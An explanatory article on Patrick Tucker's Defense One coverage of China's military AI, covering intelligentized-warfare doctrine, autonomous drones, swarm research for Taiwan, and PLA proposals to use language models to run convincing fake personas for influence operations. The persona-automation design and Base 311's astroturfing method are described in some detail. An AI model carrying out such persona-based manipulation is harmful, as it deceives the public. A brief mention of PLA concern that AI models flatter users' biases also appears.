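# Patrick Tucker's reporting on China's military AI and "intelligentized" warfare

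## Patrick Tucker, Defense One and the meaning of intelligentized warfare

Patrick Tucker is the science and technology editor of Defense One, a US trade publication on defense. His subjects include the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Chinese Communist Party. Defense One's coverage of that subject includes a Chinese theory of "intelligentized" warfare, weapons that choose their own targets, AI-written propaganda, and a race between the United States and China for the lead in AI.

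According to his Defense One author page, Tucker was previously deputy editor of *The Futurist* for nine years and wrote *The Naked Future* (2014), a book about a world that anticipates what people will do. He has also led "Genius Machines", a series of events on AI, according to *Defense One Announces Promotions Across Editorial Team to Better Cover the Future…*, an announcement by the publication's parent company, GovExec. At one of these events he discussed *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", and how old the fear of a murderous machine is. In a Defense One feature published afterwards, the writer placed his remark in the context of great-power rivalry. The difference between what Tucker says and how the publication frames it comes up often in this subject.

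Defense One began in 2013. It publishes news reporting and commentary by outside writers, and hosts live events where officials speak. In April 2021 its parent company, GovExec, reported that 77% of its audience was in the executive branch, Congress and the military (*Award-Winning Journalists Tara Copp, Jacqueline Feldscher, Jen Hlad, and Caitlin Kenney Join…*, 2021). The figure is old and comes from company publicity, but it fits the publication's stated purpose. Many of these readers help shape US defense policy or budgets, so an imprecise account of what China's military intends can have practical effects.

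### Three stages of a modern army

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the term China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses for war in which AI and autonomous systems shape sensing, decisions and strikes. Intelligentization is the third term in a sequence, after mechanization and informatization. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organization RAND, explains the three as layers, each resting on the one before. Mechanization gives the PLA modern weapons comparable in number and quality to those of other major militaries. Informatization connects those weapons and turns what they sense into data. When enough weapons are connected, they produce more data than people can handle, and intelligentization uses AI to manage the data, speed up decisions and automate some of the weapons.

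According to Bassler and Noon (2021) in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, the PLA drew its lessons about mechanization, the first stage, from the Second World War and its lessons about networks, the second, from the 1991 US campaign against Iraq. Chinese theorists expect the third stage to depend on a "cognitive space", where the side that makes better decisions faster wins, partly by breaking the other side's will to fight.

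A strike on a mobile missile launcher shows the difference between the second stage and the third. In an informatized force, a drone spots the launcher and sends video over a network to a command post. Analysts there identify the vehicle and check it against radar and satellite reports. Staff officers pick a battery within range, work out the firing data and bring the plan to a commander, who approves it. A guided missile flies to the coordinates, and a drone returns to check the damage. The network moves information quickly, but people still interpret it and match the weapon to the target.

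In an intelligentized force, software does most of that middle work. It combines the feeds, picks out the launcher, ranks it against other targets, proposes a weapon and prepares the firing data, so the first thing the commander sees may be a finished plan. Products of this kind exist at least as demonstrations. In Defense One, *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reported that Norinco, a Chinese arms manufacturer, advertises a system that automates nearly everything except the order to fire. In August 2026 the PLA unveiled software that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources in mass air strikes, according to Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026).

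Neither example requires lethal autonomy, which is the ability of a weapon, once activated, to select and attack targets without further human action. A force can be heavily intelligentized and still have people decide whether to fire. The term also covers many uses of AI besides weapons. According to an analysis published by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center, the PLA will probably use AI for intelligence work, war games, training and information warfare as well as for unmanned weapons.

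### An official goal without an official definition

In October 2017 Xi Jinping, China's leader, called on the Communist Party's congress to speed up "military intelligentization". An analyst writing for the Hoover Institution describes such ambitions as part of the long modernization of a force that was once barely mechanized. The Chinese government's 2019 defense white paper was cautious about timing. Its English version, quoted in War on the Rocks, described war as moving towards the informatized form, with "intelligent warfare" still "on the horizon".

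In 2020 Xi combined the three stages in a single formula, with the aim of a "world-class" military by the middle of the century. The 14th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2021 to 2025, then directed the military to "accelerate integrated development" of all three. Under that wording, the PLA works on the third stage while it finishes the second.

China's National Defense University took the concept further in the 2020 edition of its *Science of Military Strategy*. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) calls that edition a "decisive doctrinal turn" because it made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict and treated AI, autonomy, big data and psychological operations as essential to China's strategy.

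Bassler and Noon, by contrast, wrote in 2021 that the PLA had yet to adopt a definition of the concept, "let alone a formal plan". Researchers at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, likewise found no official guidance on the concept or on exactly how AI fits into it, and they called the existing definitions "purposefully vague". The two readings can be reconciled, because a university's strategy text can describe an idea as central to future war without telling a brigade commander which decisions to hand to software. The CSET researchers could not find guidance of this second, more practical kind.

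Analysts have no official text to quote, so they work from the thousands of commentaries, journal articles and think-tank reports that Chinese officers and academics publish. Bassler and Noon warn that the writings they used are "not authoritative", and some are plainly extravagant. One author expects *Star Wars* to "become a reality". As a result, the phrase "the PLA believes" in English-language reporting often refers to the views of a few of these officers and academics.

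### What PLA authors want from AI, and what worries them

RAND's study is the most systematic recent review of this literature. Wang and colleagues examined more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-linked journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers.

Their main finding is that much of the writing concerns the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it and checking the result. PLA authors want AI in each step. They also want it to combine information from domains such as air and sea, let many systems work together, and move data faster. They hope to gain speed and scale and to lower costs. *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, ran one or two articles a month on the subject, some by officers in operational units. One major general wrote of "instant kills". A professor at a PLA university described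 the aim as a new "generational gap" between China's forces and those of developed countries. Official media also often discuss logistics, though less dramatically, with uses that include digital stock records, quicker warehousing and faster delivery to the front.

The same authors are fairly frank about obstacles, including too little data, inadequate algorithms, and commanders who do not understand AI well enough to use it. They also worry about hidden backdoors, enemies who turn AI against the PLA, and "information cocoons", in which people see only what fits the views they already hold. In June 2026 a *PLA Daily* commentary raised a more specific version of this last worry, warning of a "severe threat" from AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases, as Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reported for the *South China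 Morning Post*.

The PLA is short of data partly because its forces lack combat experience. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research, describes a plan to make up for that inexperience with AI-enabled simulations, which would train officers and produce data for a future "command brain". PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as the next step, though a distant one.

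Wang and colleagues also looked for missing topics and found little about several dangers that Western writers routinely discuss, including AI that escapes human control, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and crisis escalation. They treat these as possible blind spots. The inference is reasonable but weak, since officers may discuss in classified settings what they do not publish. The RAND researchers also acknowledge a broader limit, which is that journal articles may not match what units do. The study is good evidence of what PLA authors find worth publishing, but much weaker evidence of the PLA's capabilities.

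### Speed against party control

A kill chain that runs in seconds gains little if the order to fire takes an hour to arrive. PLA writers argued about this problem publicly in the second half of 2026. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), which draws on the *South China Morning Post*, counts at least four *PLA Daily* articles since July 30 that favor giving frontline commanders more freedom.

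The first of them called mission command the "basic mode of distributed operations". Mission command is the Western practice of giving subordinates an objective and letting them decide how to achieve it. In October, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that troops in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level". They proposed that a unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again when things settle. They also argued that this would help forces survive, since large fixed headquarters are easy to find and hit, and a unit that already holds authority can keep fighting after losing its headquarters.

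In November two researchers at the PLA's Air Force Research Institute wrote about Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield system that gives frontline units shared targeting data. By their account, a Ukrainian unit can strike without asking again if the target is inside its assigned area and a superior has already delegated the authority. The speed depends on that delegation as well as on the common picture the software supplies.

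That decision is the hard part for the PLA because a party committee oversees major decisions in each unit, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar, an officer who represents the party. Shi and Zhao kept their proposal within these bounds by reserving strategic and campaign-level operations for centralized command. In January, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) had already written in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future…* that some PLA researchers advocate mission command while Beijing prefers centralized political control, a conflict RAND calls "a fundamental tension".

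AI can support either centralized or decentralized command. Delta-style software can push decisions down to a platoon, but the same sensors and networks can also let a distant headquarters see everything, which gives it a reason to make every decision itself. The theorists whom Bassler and Noon read in 2021 leaned towards centralized command and hoped that AI would greatly improve its decisions. Bassler and Noon thought this could become a weakness, because a highly centralized system gives an enemy a few valuable targets.

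China's official position has consistently been that AI cannot replace commanders. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number of articles that reserve the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while coverage of AI in general rose 2.6-fold. The counts are based on keywords and nearby phrases, so they measure how often the newspaper repeats a message. Lim notes that they cannot show what officers privately believe.

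Lim discusses the message alongside the purges at the top of the PLA. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Only one of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 remains, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim argues that the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both stem from Xi's distrust of his commanders. This account of Xi's motives is speculative, since nobody outside the leadership can check it. The purges more clearly create a practical problem, because a doctrine that relies on experienced humans to supervise fast machines is harder to carry out when the PLA has just lost several of its most senior officers.

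### Who explains the doctrine in Defense One

Defense One has published a good deal on these ideas, but most of the identifiable explanations are by people other than Tucker. It published Bassler and Noon's commentary in 2021. Bassler was a fellow at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, and a former Defense Department civilian. Bassler and Noon recommend, among other things, that the US military talk more openly about what the PLA is doing. They also acknowledge real uncertainty over whether China is near a military revolution or "merely stumbling along".

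P.W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, and Tye Graham wrote the March 2025 article on Norinco. *China's Technology and Military*, a list of selected articles on Singer's website, includes two dozen pieces for Defense One, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, on Chinese drones, military logistics, the new Information Support Force and the PLA's interest in deceiving enemy AI. A reader who remembers Defense One's coverage of Chinese military AI may well be thinking of Singer's articles.

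An earlier Defense One article, *China, Russia, and the US Are All Building Centers for Military AI* (2018), falls within Tucker's beat, but his authorship is unconfirmed. The copy that Argentina's National Defense University (UNDEF) reposted as *China, Rusia y los EE. UU. están construyendo centros Inteligencia Artificial para uso militar* has no byline. The article compares the three countries' approaches. The Pentagon wanted its new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to repeat the success of Project Maven, an object-recognition program. The Kremlin closely directed Russia's effort, which centered on a planned research town called Era. China combined civilian and military research across several laboratories.

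The details about China came from Elsa Kania, then at the Center for a New American Security, who listed new AI institutes at two PLA institutions and a military laboratory at Tsinghua University. The article describes the American and Russian efforts as "behind China" without attributing that judgment to anyone. In context, the phrase refers to who had opened a center first, not whose AI worked better. The article does not discuss intelligentized warfare.

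Tucker's listed work suggests that he seldom explains the doctrine himself. His author page in late 2024 listed 20 items, on subjects from Ukrainian phone networks to robot forklifts. Four mentioned China in the headline or the summary below it, and all four started from the American side: an industry report that wanted more federal money for quantum sensing, a US rule against investment in Chinese AI, a general's warning about war in Asia, and a letter from senators. None was about PLA doctrine. Twenty headlines from one season are a small sample of a long career, but they suggest that his contribution is reporting what American officials and companies say about China's weapons and intentions.

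## Autonomous weapons and drone swarms

In November 2019, Tucker reported in Defense One on a speech by Mark Esper, then US secretary of defense ("SecDef"), to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. The article was titled *SecDef: China Is Exporting Killer Robots to the Mideast*. Asia Times reprinted most of the text and credited the report to Tucker.

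A headline about autonomous drones can rest on any of four facts: a manufacturer advertises a drone as autonomous, a test shows that it can find and attack a target without an operator, a foreign buyer takes delivery of it, or an army lets it choose its own targets in battle. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft* (Ehret, 2018), a report for the news agency AFP, cited Chinese media as saying that Iraq's army had used the Chinese-made CH-4 drone for at least 260 strikes on the Islamic State group. This is evidence that the CH-4 was exported and used in combat, but not that it could attack autonomously, since human operators flew many drones of that generation by remote control.

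### What Esper said and what the article added

The Pentagon published the speech as *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Esper said the Chinese government was already exporting some of its most advanced military drones to the Middle East and would export stealth drones once they were ready. He then said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including the ability to carry out lethal strikes. He did not name the manufacturers of the autonomous drones, their buyers, or the region where they were being sold.

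Tucker's opening sentence combines Esper's two statements, saying that China is exporting to the Middle East drones "that it advertises as having lethal autonomy". This makes clear that the autonomy is an advertised feature, but Esper did not say that the autonomous drones were going to the Middle East. In the next sentence, Tucker wrote that a senior defense official had for the first time "acknowledged" that China was selling "drones capable of taking life with little or no human oversight". "Acknowledged" implies that the claim is true, but Esper had only described an advertisement. The headline also leaves out the advertising and calls the drones killer robots, though an editor may have written it.

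Tucker then quoted both of Esper's statements in full, including the word "advertised". Readers who got as far as the fourth sentence could therefore correct the first two, but anyone who saw only the headline would have missed that word.

Another trade publication, Breaking Defense, handled the same speech differently. Its headline, *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics*, was not restrained either, but the article's first sentence describes drones that Chinese companies "claim" can carry out lethal airstrikes autonomously. The reporter added that Esper had clearly stressed the word "advertised", which suggested some doubt about whether the drones were as capable as their makers said. The transcript cannot confirm that he stressed the word, and Esper also urged listeners that day not to think officials were "overstating the problem".

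The same reporter explained, as Tucker's article did not, that indiscriminate weapons are much easier to build than ones that spare civilians. Software that fires at anything roughly the size and temperature of a human body is far simpler than software that can tell a soldier from a bystander. A company could therefore truthfully call a very crude weapon autonomous.

### Where the Blowfish claims came from

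Tucker illustrated Esper's point with the Chinese drone maker Ziyan and its Blowfish A3, "essentially a helicopter drone outfitted with a machine gun". He quoted Ziyan's marketing claim that the drone "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including reconnaissance and "targeted precision strikes". Esper had not mentioned Ziyan, though Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, thought Esper may have been referring to one of its products.

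It is unclear which model the quotation describes. Nine months earlier, Greg Allen had quoted the same sentence in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and cited Ziyan's web page for the older Blowfish A2. Ziyan may have reused its copy for the new model, or Tucker may have attached the sentence to the wrong one. More importantly, the description could fit either a drone that flies itself to a location and hits a target its operator has picked, or one that picks the target itself.

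Tucker next cited Allen's paper as reporting that Ziyan "is negotiating" to sell the A2 to Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. This was weaker support for a headline about exports to the Middle East, because negotiations are not exports and Pakistan is outside the region. Tucker left out the best support available, a completed sale to the United Arab Emirates that Allen had also reported.

Allen's source for the sale and the talks was Ehret's AFP report from the Zhuhai air show in November 2018. At Ziyan's stand, Ehret spoke to Wu Xiaozhen, the company's overseas project director, who was handing out brochures for the A2, a helicopter drone 62 centimeters tall with Kevlar armor. "We can add an AK-47 or a machine gun", Wu said, or whatever else the customer wanted. Ehret reported that Abu Dhabi was already a customer and that the Saudis and Pakistanis were in discussions. Nothing in the passage concerns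 autonomy. The talks were a year old when Tucker described them in the present tense. Allen's CNAS paper may have contributed to that, since it misdates the talks to November 2019, nine months after the paper was published.

Allen was by then chief of strategy and communications at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Esper's speech closely resembles his paper. Both describe advanced drones already going to the Middle East, with stealth models to follow when available. Both also list low-cost, long-range "autonomous and unmanned submarines" in nearly identical wording. Esper's speechwriters very probably used the paper. If so, Tucker's article appears to have two sources, a secretary of defense and an expert, when it mostly had one. Allen based his claims about Ziyan on a company website and a conversation at a sales stand.

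This evidence shows that Ziyan advertised an armed drone as autonomous, and there is some evidence of a sale to the Emirates. It does not show that a Blowfish ever selected and attacked a target without an operator, in a test or in war. Allen went further, writing that Chinese firms were selling armed drones with "significant amounts of combat autonomy", and Tucker quoted a similar line from the paper. Allen's only evidence for this claim was the Ziyan web page.

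### Why autonomy is hard to see from outside

Kania points out that an observer cannot judge a drone's autonomy by looking at it, because the same aircraft may fly by remote control or under its own software. Chinese descriptions, like those in Ziyan's brochure, are not much help either. The designer of the GJ-1, an armed drone of the PLA Air Force, called it "highly intelligent", but the ability he cited was landing by itself when something unexpected happened, which has nothing to do with choosing whom to attack.

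Official definitions differ too. A US Defense Department directive defines autonomous weapons by their lethal autonomy, and Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent. Since 2011, the PLA's official dictionary has defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, which is fairly close to the American idea. At the United Nations in April 2018, Chinese diplomats said they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but defined them very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon had to be lethal, operate with no human control throughout the task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn on its own in ways that exceed human expectations.

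Hardly any military would want a weapon like that. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would fall outside the proposed ban. Allen called the definition "bizarrely narrow", and Kania argued that it let China look supportive of a ban while it kept developing the weapons militaries want. Under its own definition, China could sell the drone Esper described and still deny that it was selling lethal autonomous weapons.

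Kania concluded in 2020 that there was no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon fully matching its dictionary's definition, though several systems had comparable functions. She added that the PLA's capabilities very likely exceeded what could be learned from open sources, and that some of what China does reveal could be meant to mislead.

### Zeng Yi's forecast and Norinco's own product

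Tucker also wrote that Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the Chinese arms manufacturer Norinco, had made a prediction that can now be tested: "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting." Zeng forecast that this could come as early as 2025.

Zeng spoke at the Xiangshan Forum, a defense conference in Beijing, in October 2018. Tucker's article combines two predictions that are separate in Allen's paper, his likely source. In the paper, the line about no people fighting has no date, and 2025 appears in a more modest prediction that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by then. Bertolotti, a member of the Italian delegation, also summarized the speech in *Artificial Intelligence and the evolution of warfare*. He wrote that Zeng expected automatic systems to take a leading role in training and direct combat, but did not mention 2025. His summary does not support the version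 in Defense One, though it is only a paragraph long, so the omission proves little.

The forecast, as Tucker worded it, was wrong, because people were still fighting and dying in Ukraine throughout 2025. Chinese military specialists had expected people to remain in combat. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), a study for the US research organization CNA, cites a 2024 article by authors from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences who cautioned that uncrewed platforms were not yet ready to replace most soldiers. A professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote in 2023 that uncrewed forces would work alongside crewed ones.

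The prediction in Allen's paper is harder to judge because the result depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. Chinese work on missiles that recognize targets automatically is older than the debate about killer robots, and some of those missiles might qualify under a loose definition. Under the stricter definition, Norinco's own Intelligent Precision Strike System, shown at Zhuhai in November 2024, is evidence against its executive's prediction because a person gives the order to fire.

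That system does a lot before that point. In a recent PLA exercise, according to Singer and Graham in Defense One, it sent out drones, used their data to build a model of the battlefield, tracked targets, drew up strike plans, passed firing information to the weapons and organized follow-up strikes. The evidence for it is somewhat better than for the Blowfish, since there was at least an exercise, but the claim that nearly all of this happened autonomously still comes from the manufacturer, in a video playing in Norinco's booth.

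A human order to fire may also involve less human judgment than it seems to. An officer who receives a finished plan and has a few seconds to decide may have little basis for refusing. Singer and Graham write that such products "blur the line" between human oversight and machine execution. How much the officer decides depends on training, time and what the screen shows, and a sales video is poor evidence of any of these.

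### What makes a group of drones a swarm

Much of the Chinese research on autonomy concerns drones that work together. The Cipher Brief gives a common definition of a swarm as at least three drones that act autonomously and coordinate like birds or insects. The hundreds of drones in a typical light show do not qualify, because they fly preplanned routes and cannot make new ones if the wind or an enemy disrupts the plan.

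In a true swarm, each drone uses its own decision rules to act on what it senses and what its neighbors report, so no central computer has to direct every move. If one drone crashes during a search, others take over its share. In principle, this makes the swarm hard to defeat because there is no leader to shoot down.

The difficulty is that drones that share information by radio are vulnerable to jamming. Chinese writers know this well because they also study how to stop other countries' swarms. Ditter found methods in their journals that include interfering with satellite navigation, the link to the operator and the links between drones. One 2023 article concluded that a swarm whose communications are blocked is "limited or even useless". Another PLA author worried that an enemy might decipher the swarm's algorithms, and recommended separate encryption for different subgroups.

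Researchers therefore look for ways to coordinate with less radio traffic. A drone can use onboard cameras and other sensors to estimate its own position and its neighbors'. It can also follow rules given to the whole group before takeoff, and exchange brief updates whenever a link comes back. But each drone then works from older and less complete information. Two drones may pursue the same target and leave another uncovered, and a drone that has lost contact may keep following an outdated plan. Coordination under jamming is good enough if such mistakes are rare enough for the group to still do its job.

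Jamming also links swarm research to lethal autonomy. Drones can search an area together and wait for a person to approve each attack, but approval requires a working communications link. Designers must decide beforehand whether drones that lose the link will hold their fire or continue under the authority they had at launch. Breaking Defense's reporter noted in 2019 that a weapon that fires without human approval does not need the secure, jam-resistant communications that human oversight requires. A military that expects heavy jamming therefore has a practical reason to give up some control, whatever its official policy on the role of commanders.

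Chinese tests have become larger and more ambitious. In 2020 the state-owned electronics company CETC reported testing a truck that could launch 48 fixed-wing drones and a helicopter that released others. In May 2021 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a CETC launcher that could launch 200. A PLA Air Force colonel called that test an important step toward a "true swarm", which implies that he did not think the PLA had one yet. In January 2026 CCTV broadcast a test by the National University of Defense Technology. The swarm had been trained in simulators and in real flights, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). According to the program, the drones could divide tasks among themselves and scout and strike several targets at once.

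The ratio of one person to 200 drones does not measure swarming. Two specialists in distributed systems, writing in War on the Rocks, explicitly exclude one person operating a hundred drones from their definition. They have interviewed at least a hundred experts and say they have seen no evidence of true swarming in China or elsewhere. They require a group that adapts to changing circumstances "at machine speed" and achieves more than its members could separately. A group that falls short of this demanding standard could still be dangerous. But applying the standard requires knowing how much each drone decided for itself and what happened when something went wrong, which a television broadcast leaves out. In a well-known Chinese test in 2022, drones found their way through a bamboo forest without hitting the stalks, but The Cipher Brief points out that nobody was shooting at them.

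### Plans for Taiwan

Ditter's study is the fullest account of what the PLA might want swarms for. He read Chinese military and technical writings, most of them from 2020 to 2024, and concluded that the PLA is developing swarms with an amphibious landing on Taiwan and a blockade of the island in mind.

His account of a landing relies partly on a 2020 article from the National University of Defense Technology, which gave swarms tasks at every stage. During the crossing, drones would watch for threats and deliver supplies. At the beach, they would lure enemy radars away from the main force, jam air defenses and attack hidden strongholds. Afterwards, they would clear obstacles, find targets for long-range weapons and protect crewed aircraft. The article acknowledged that Chinese swarm research was still "in the theoretical research stage".

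A year later, an amphibious brigade of the PLA's 73rd Group Army used small rotary-wing drones in an island-landing exercise, which CCTV presented as the first use of a swarm to lead such an attack. In the broadcast, drones located the enemy and troops then struck it. According to a later article in *Weapon*, a magazine that Norinco sponsors, some drones also jammed the enemy and others made suicide attacks. It is unclear from either account whether the attacking drones chose their targets or received them from an operator. Ditter writes that the research "may be moving past the theoretical phase" into testing and experimentation.

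In June 2024 a team led by Chen Huijie, a PLA engineer, published a simulation of a blockade that used only uncrewed systems against an island shaped roughly like Taiwan. Missile launchers defended the island, and enemy ships and submarines patrolled around it. The blockading force, based on the mainland, had large reconnaissance drones, strike drones, smaller drones for a closer look, and cruise missiles that home in on radar signals. Adding more or better drones "did not necessarily yield better results", but in the simulation a large and varied enough force could control the island and its waters and keep outside help away.

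The first finding is probably more useful because it suggests that the mix of drones matters as well as the number. The claim of control depends heavily on the scenario. The largest reconnaissance drones, for example, fly above 20 kilometers, where most air-defense missiles cannot reach them. The result might be very different if a defender could reach them or break the links between the different types of drone. A 2022 Chinese article also cites simulations at the US Naval Postgraduate School in which an average of 2.8 out of eight attacking drones got past the defenses of a destroyer with the Aegis air-defense system. That is a serious finding about ship defense, but it does not show that the PLA can coordinate such an attack at sea.

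Some of the most dramatic language describes fairly ordinary tasks. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy predicted in 2023 that drones would become the "killer weapon" in operations against Taiwan. They proposed using drones for reconnaissance, electronic warfare and early warning for ships, none of which requires a drone to decide to kill.

China may not need true swarms for its drones to matter in such a war. In *China's Burgeoning Drone Arsenal Shows Power of Civil-Military Fusion*, a Defense One article, Singer and Van Oudenaren (2025) expected China to use drones against Taiwan on an unprecedented scale, thanks to its huge civilian drone industry. They also thought its manufacturing capacity would become a major advantage in a long war. According to a US trade association cited by Ditter, China has 90% of the world's consumer drone market. Factories can replace lost drones whether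 or not the drones coordinate well. Ditter warns, though, that production figures are not enough to judge what the PLA can do with its drones, since the same aircraft can perform very different missions depending on its software.

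## Generative AI and Chinese influence on public opinion in Taiwan

Some PLA writers hope to win a conflict over Taiwan with far less destruction than a landing or a blockade would cause, by getting the other side to give up. Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) explains their reasoning in *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress. In the total wars of the 20th century, each side tried to exhaust the other's forces and resources. If an enemy can decide to surrender long before those run out, a military can try to influence that decision instead.

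In the mid-2000s the PLA organized this work as the "Three Warfares" of psychological, public opinion and legal warfare. Since the late 2010s its researchers have preferred the term "cognitive domain operations", which treats people's thinking as a place to fight, alongside the physical world and information networks. Beauchamp-Mustafaga sees the concept as an update of the Three Warfares for the intelligentized era. The concept is not yet the PLA's official view. The military's 2011 dictionary predates the new terms, and the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* lists different new domains, including the deep sea and the polar regions.

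China's interest in foreign opinion came partly from fear. The PLA's first duty is to keep the Communist Party in power, and the Arab Spring of the early 2010s convinced Chinese officials that social media could help bring down authoritarian governments. ChatGPT revived the worry. *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media*, a RAND paper by Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2023), reports that the party-run *China Daily* warned that ChatGPT could help Washington spread disinformation. Much PLA writing on the subject is about this American threat, so it is hard to tell whether the PLA is warning about such operations or planning its own.

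### What RAND expected language models to change

In earlier campaigns, convincing posts required many human writers, while cheap automated accounts posted the same messages repeatedly until the platforms removed them. A language model can write thousands of different posts in a chosen dialect and reply to the people who answer.

Marcellino and colleagues thought the big change would be in "the plausibility of the messenger rather than the message". Someone who has chatted online for months about a sports team and family dinners is more believable when they occasionally bring up politics. Thousands of accounts with this kind of history would make astroturfing, the use of false personas to fake broad public support for an opinion, much harder to spot.

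PLA researchers had described much of this before the tools existed. In 2018, researchers at Base 311, the PLA's only known unit dedicated to influence operations, published what RAND considers a probable how-to guide for Facebook. The researchers recommended joining existing communities, talking about harmless subjects, and introducing the political message at the right time.

A year later Li Bicheng, a career PLA researcher, and his coauthors, one of them from Base 311, proposed automating the work. Their system would take orders from a command center and choose a text generator to suit the topic and emotional tone. It would write posts in the voice of a particular character, time them according to public opinion, publish them, and coordinate many characters at once. Li complained that existing bots wrote mechanically, with no sign of age, occupation or personality. Large language models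 largely solve that problem, and RAND thought the models might also help with timing and coordination.

According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, the PLA largely ignored ChatGPT until March 2023. A month later, an article with a coauthor from CETC, the company behind several of China's swarm tests, predicted that bots with personalities and political leanings would be more influential and better hidden than human-run astroturfing. Another article proposed using AI to split an enemy's society into small groups, each in the kind of "information cocoon" that PLA authors fear on their own side.

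### How Defense One reported the RAND paper

Defense One's *How China could use generative AI to manipulate the globe on Taiwan* covered the paper in September 2023 and also drew on comments RAND researchers made to reporters. It is unconfirmed whether Tucker wrote the article.

According to the article, China was worse than Russia at online disinformation because its government had blocked so much foreign media that the PLA understood foreign cultures poorly. The article argues that language models could fill that gap, allowing the PLA to create large numbers of false personas, along with false news articles and research papers to back them up. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told reporters that Taiwan's 2024 presidential election was "logically the next target".

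This is broadly faithful to the paper, but the paper's point about censorship is mainly about the United States. It argues that China's internet controls had left the PLA without the detailed knowledge of American society it would need to match Russia's 2016 campaign. In Taiwan, Chinese propagandists had made simpler mistakes, such as using mainland China's simplified characters instead of Taiwan's traditional ones. MERICS's *In a savvy disinformation offensive, China takes aim at Taiwan election* gives the same example. A language model or a careful editor can fix that. Sounding Taiwanese is harder, but RAND thought a model trained further on Taiwanese social media could do it.

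The article also makes Li's work look more official and more current than the paper does. It says he "was tasked with" finding military uses for AI, but RAND wrote only that he had "likely helped" the PLA use AI. Li lists a civilian university as his employer, although RAND thinks he probably kept his military ties. The article presents his complaint about clumsy bots as current, but according to the paper he made it in 2019. His newer research on emotional text used a version of BERT, an older Google model, and RAND classed it with the previous generation of manipulation technology.

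The article quotes RAND's point that language models need "massive amounts" of training data and that PLA researchers had complained about poor internal data-sharing, though the example RAND cites for that complaint is from 2016. The RAND paper also gives reasons to think the shortage matters less than it seems. Building a large model takes enormous amounts of text, but about 100 labeled examples may be enough to teach an existing model to imitate a particular type of person. China could also draw on domestic surveillance and perhaps on data from Chinese-owned platforms.

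The most important omissions concern evidence. Marcellino and colleagues wrote that they had no evidence that Beijing was using generative AI to write and publish social media posts, and that it was unclear how much even convincing campaigns of this kind achieve. Foreign researchers had judged China's influence on the result of Taiwan's 2020 election "minimal at best", though they saw some signs that it had worsened polarization. Marcellino and colleagues also asked whether the party would let a model depart from approved narratives, even in covert propaganda abroad. If not, censorship would still make the propaganda less persuasive, however much the model knew about Taiwan.

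The article reported one caveat, that the researchers had no specific information "indicating Taiwan will be a major target". Taken literally, this seems to conflict with the paper's description of Taiwan as "the focal point" of China's foreign social media manipulation. The researchers probably meant that they knew of no specific plan to use generative AI there. The same sentence in the article also mentions US officials' warnings of a possible invasion by 2027, which are little evidence about propaganda either way.

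### Taiwan's fact-checkers

A companion article, Defense One's *Taiwan is using generative AI to fight Chinese disinfo*, came out the same month. Tucker's authorship is again unconfirmed. The article reported on a Washington summit where Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's minister of digital affairs, discussed volunteer groups such as Cofacts. People can forward dubious messages to the Cofacts chatbot. Human editors check each message, add it to a database and send back a verdict.

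There were few volunteers compared with the people and money behind Chinese campaigns. Tang said they had therefore adapted a language model that year to help explain false claims and add context, and were "no longer outnumbered." The model ran on laptops, so the volunteers did not depend on the government or a company, which Tang considered important for their credibility.

The article has no figures on how accurate the model was or how many people saw the corrections. A service like Cofacts also depends on someone being suspicious enough to forward a message. That works reasonably well for a false rumor, but less well for a friendly account that posts mostly about sports.

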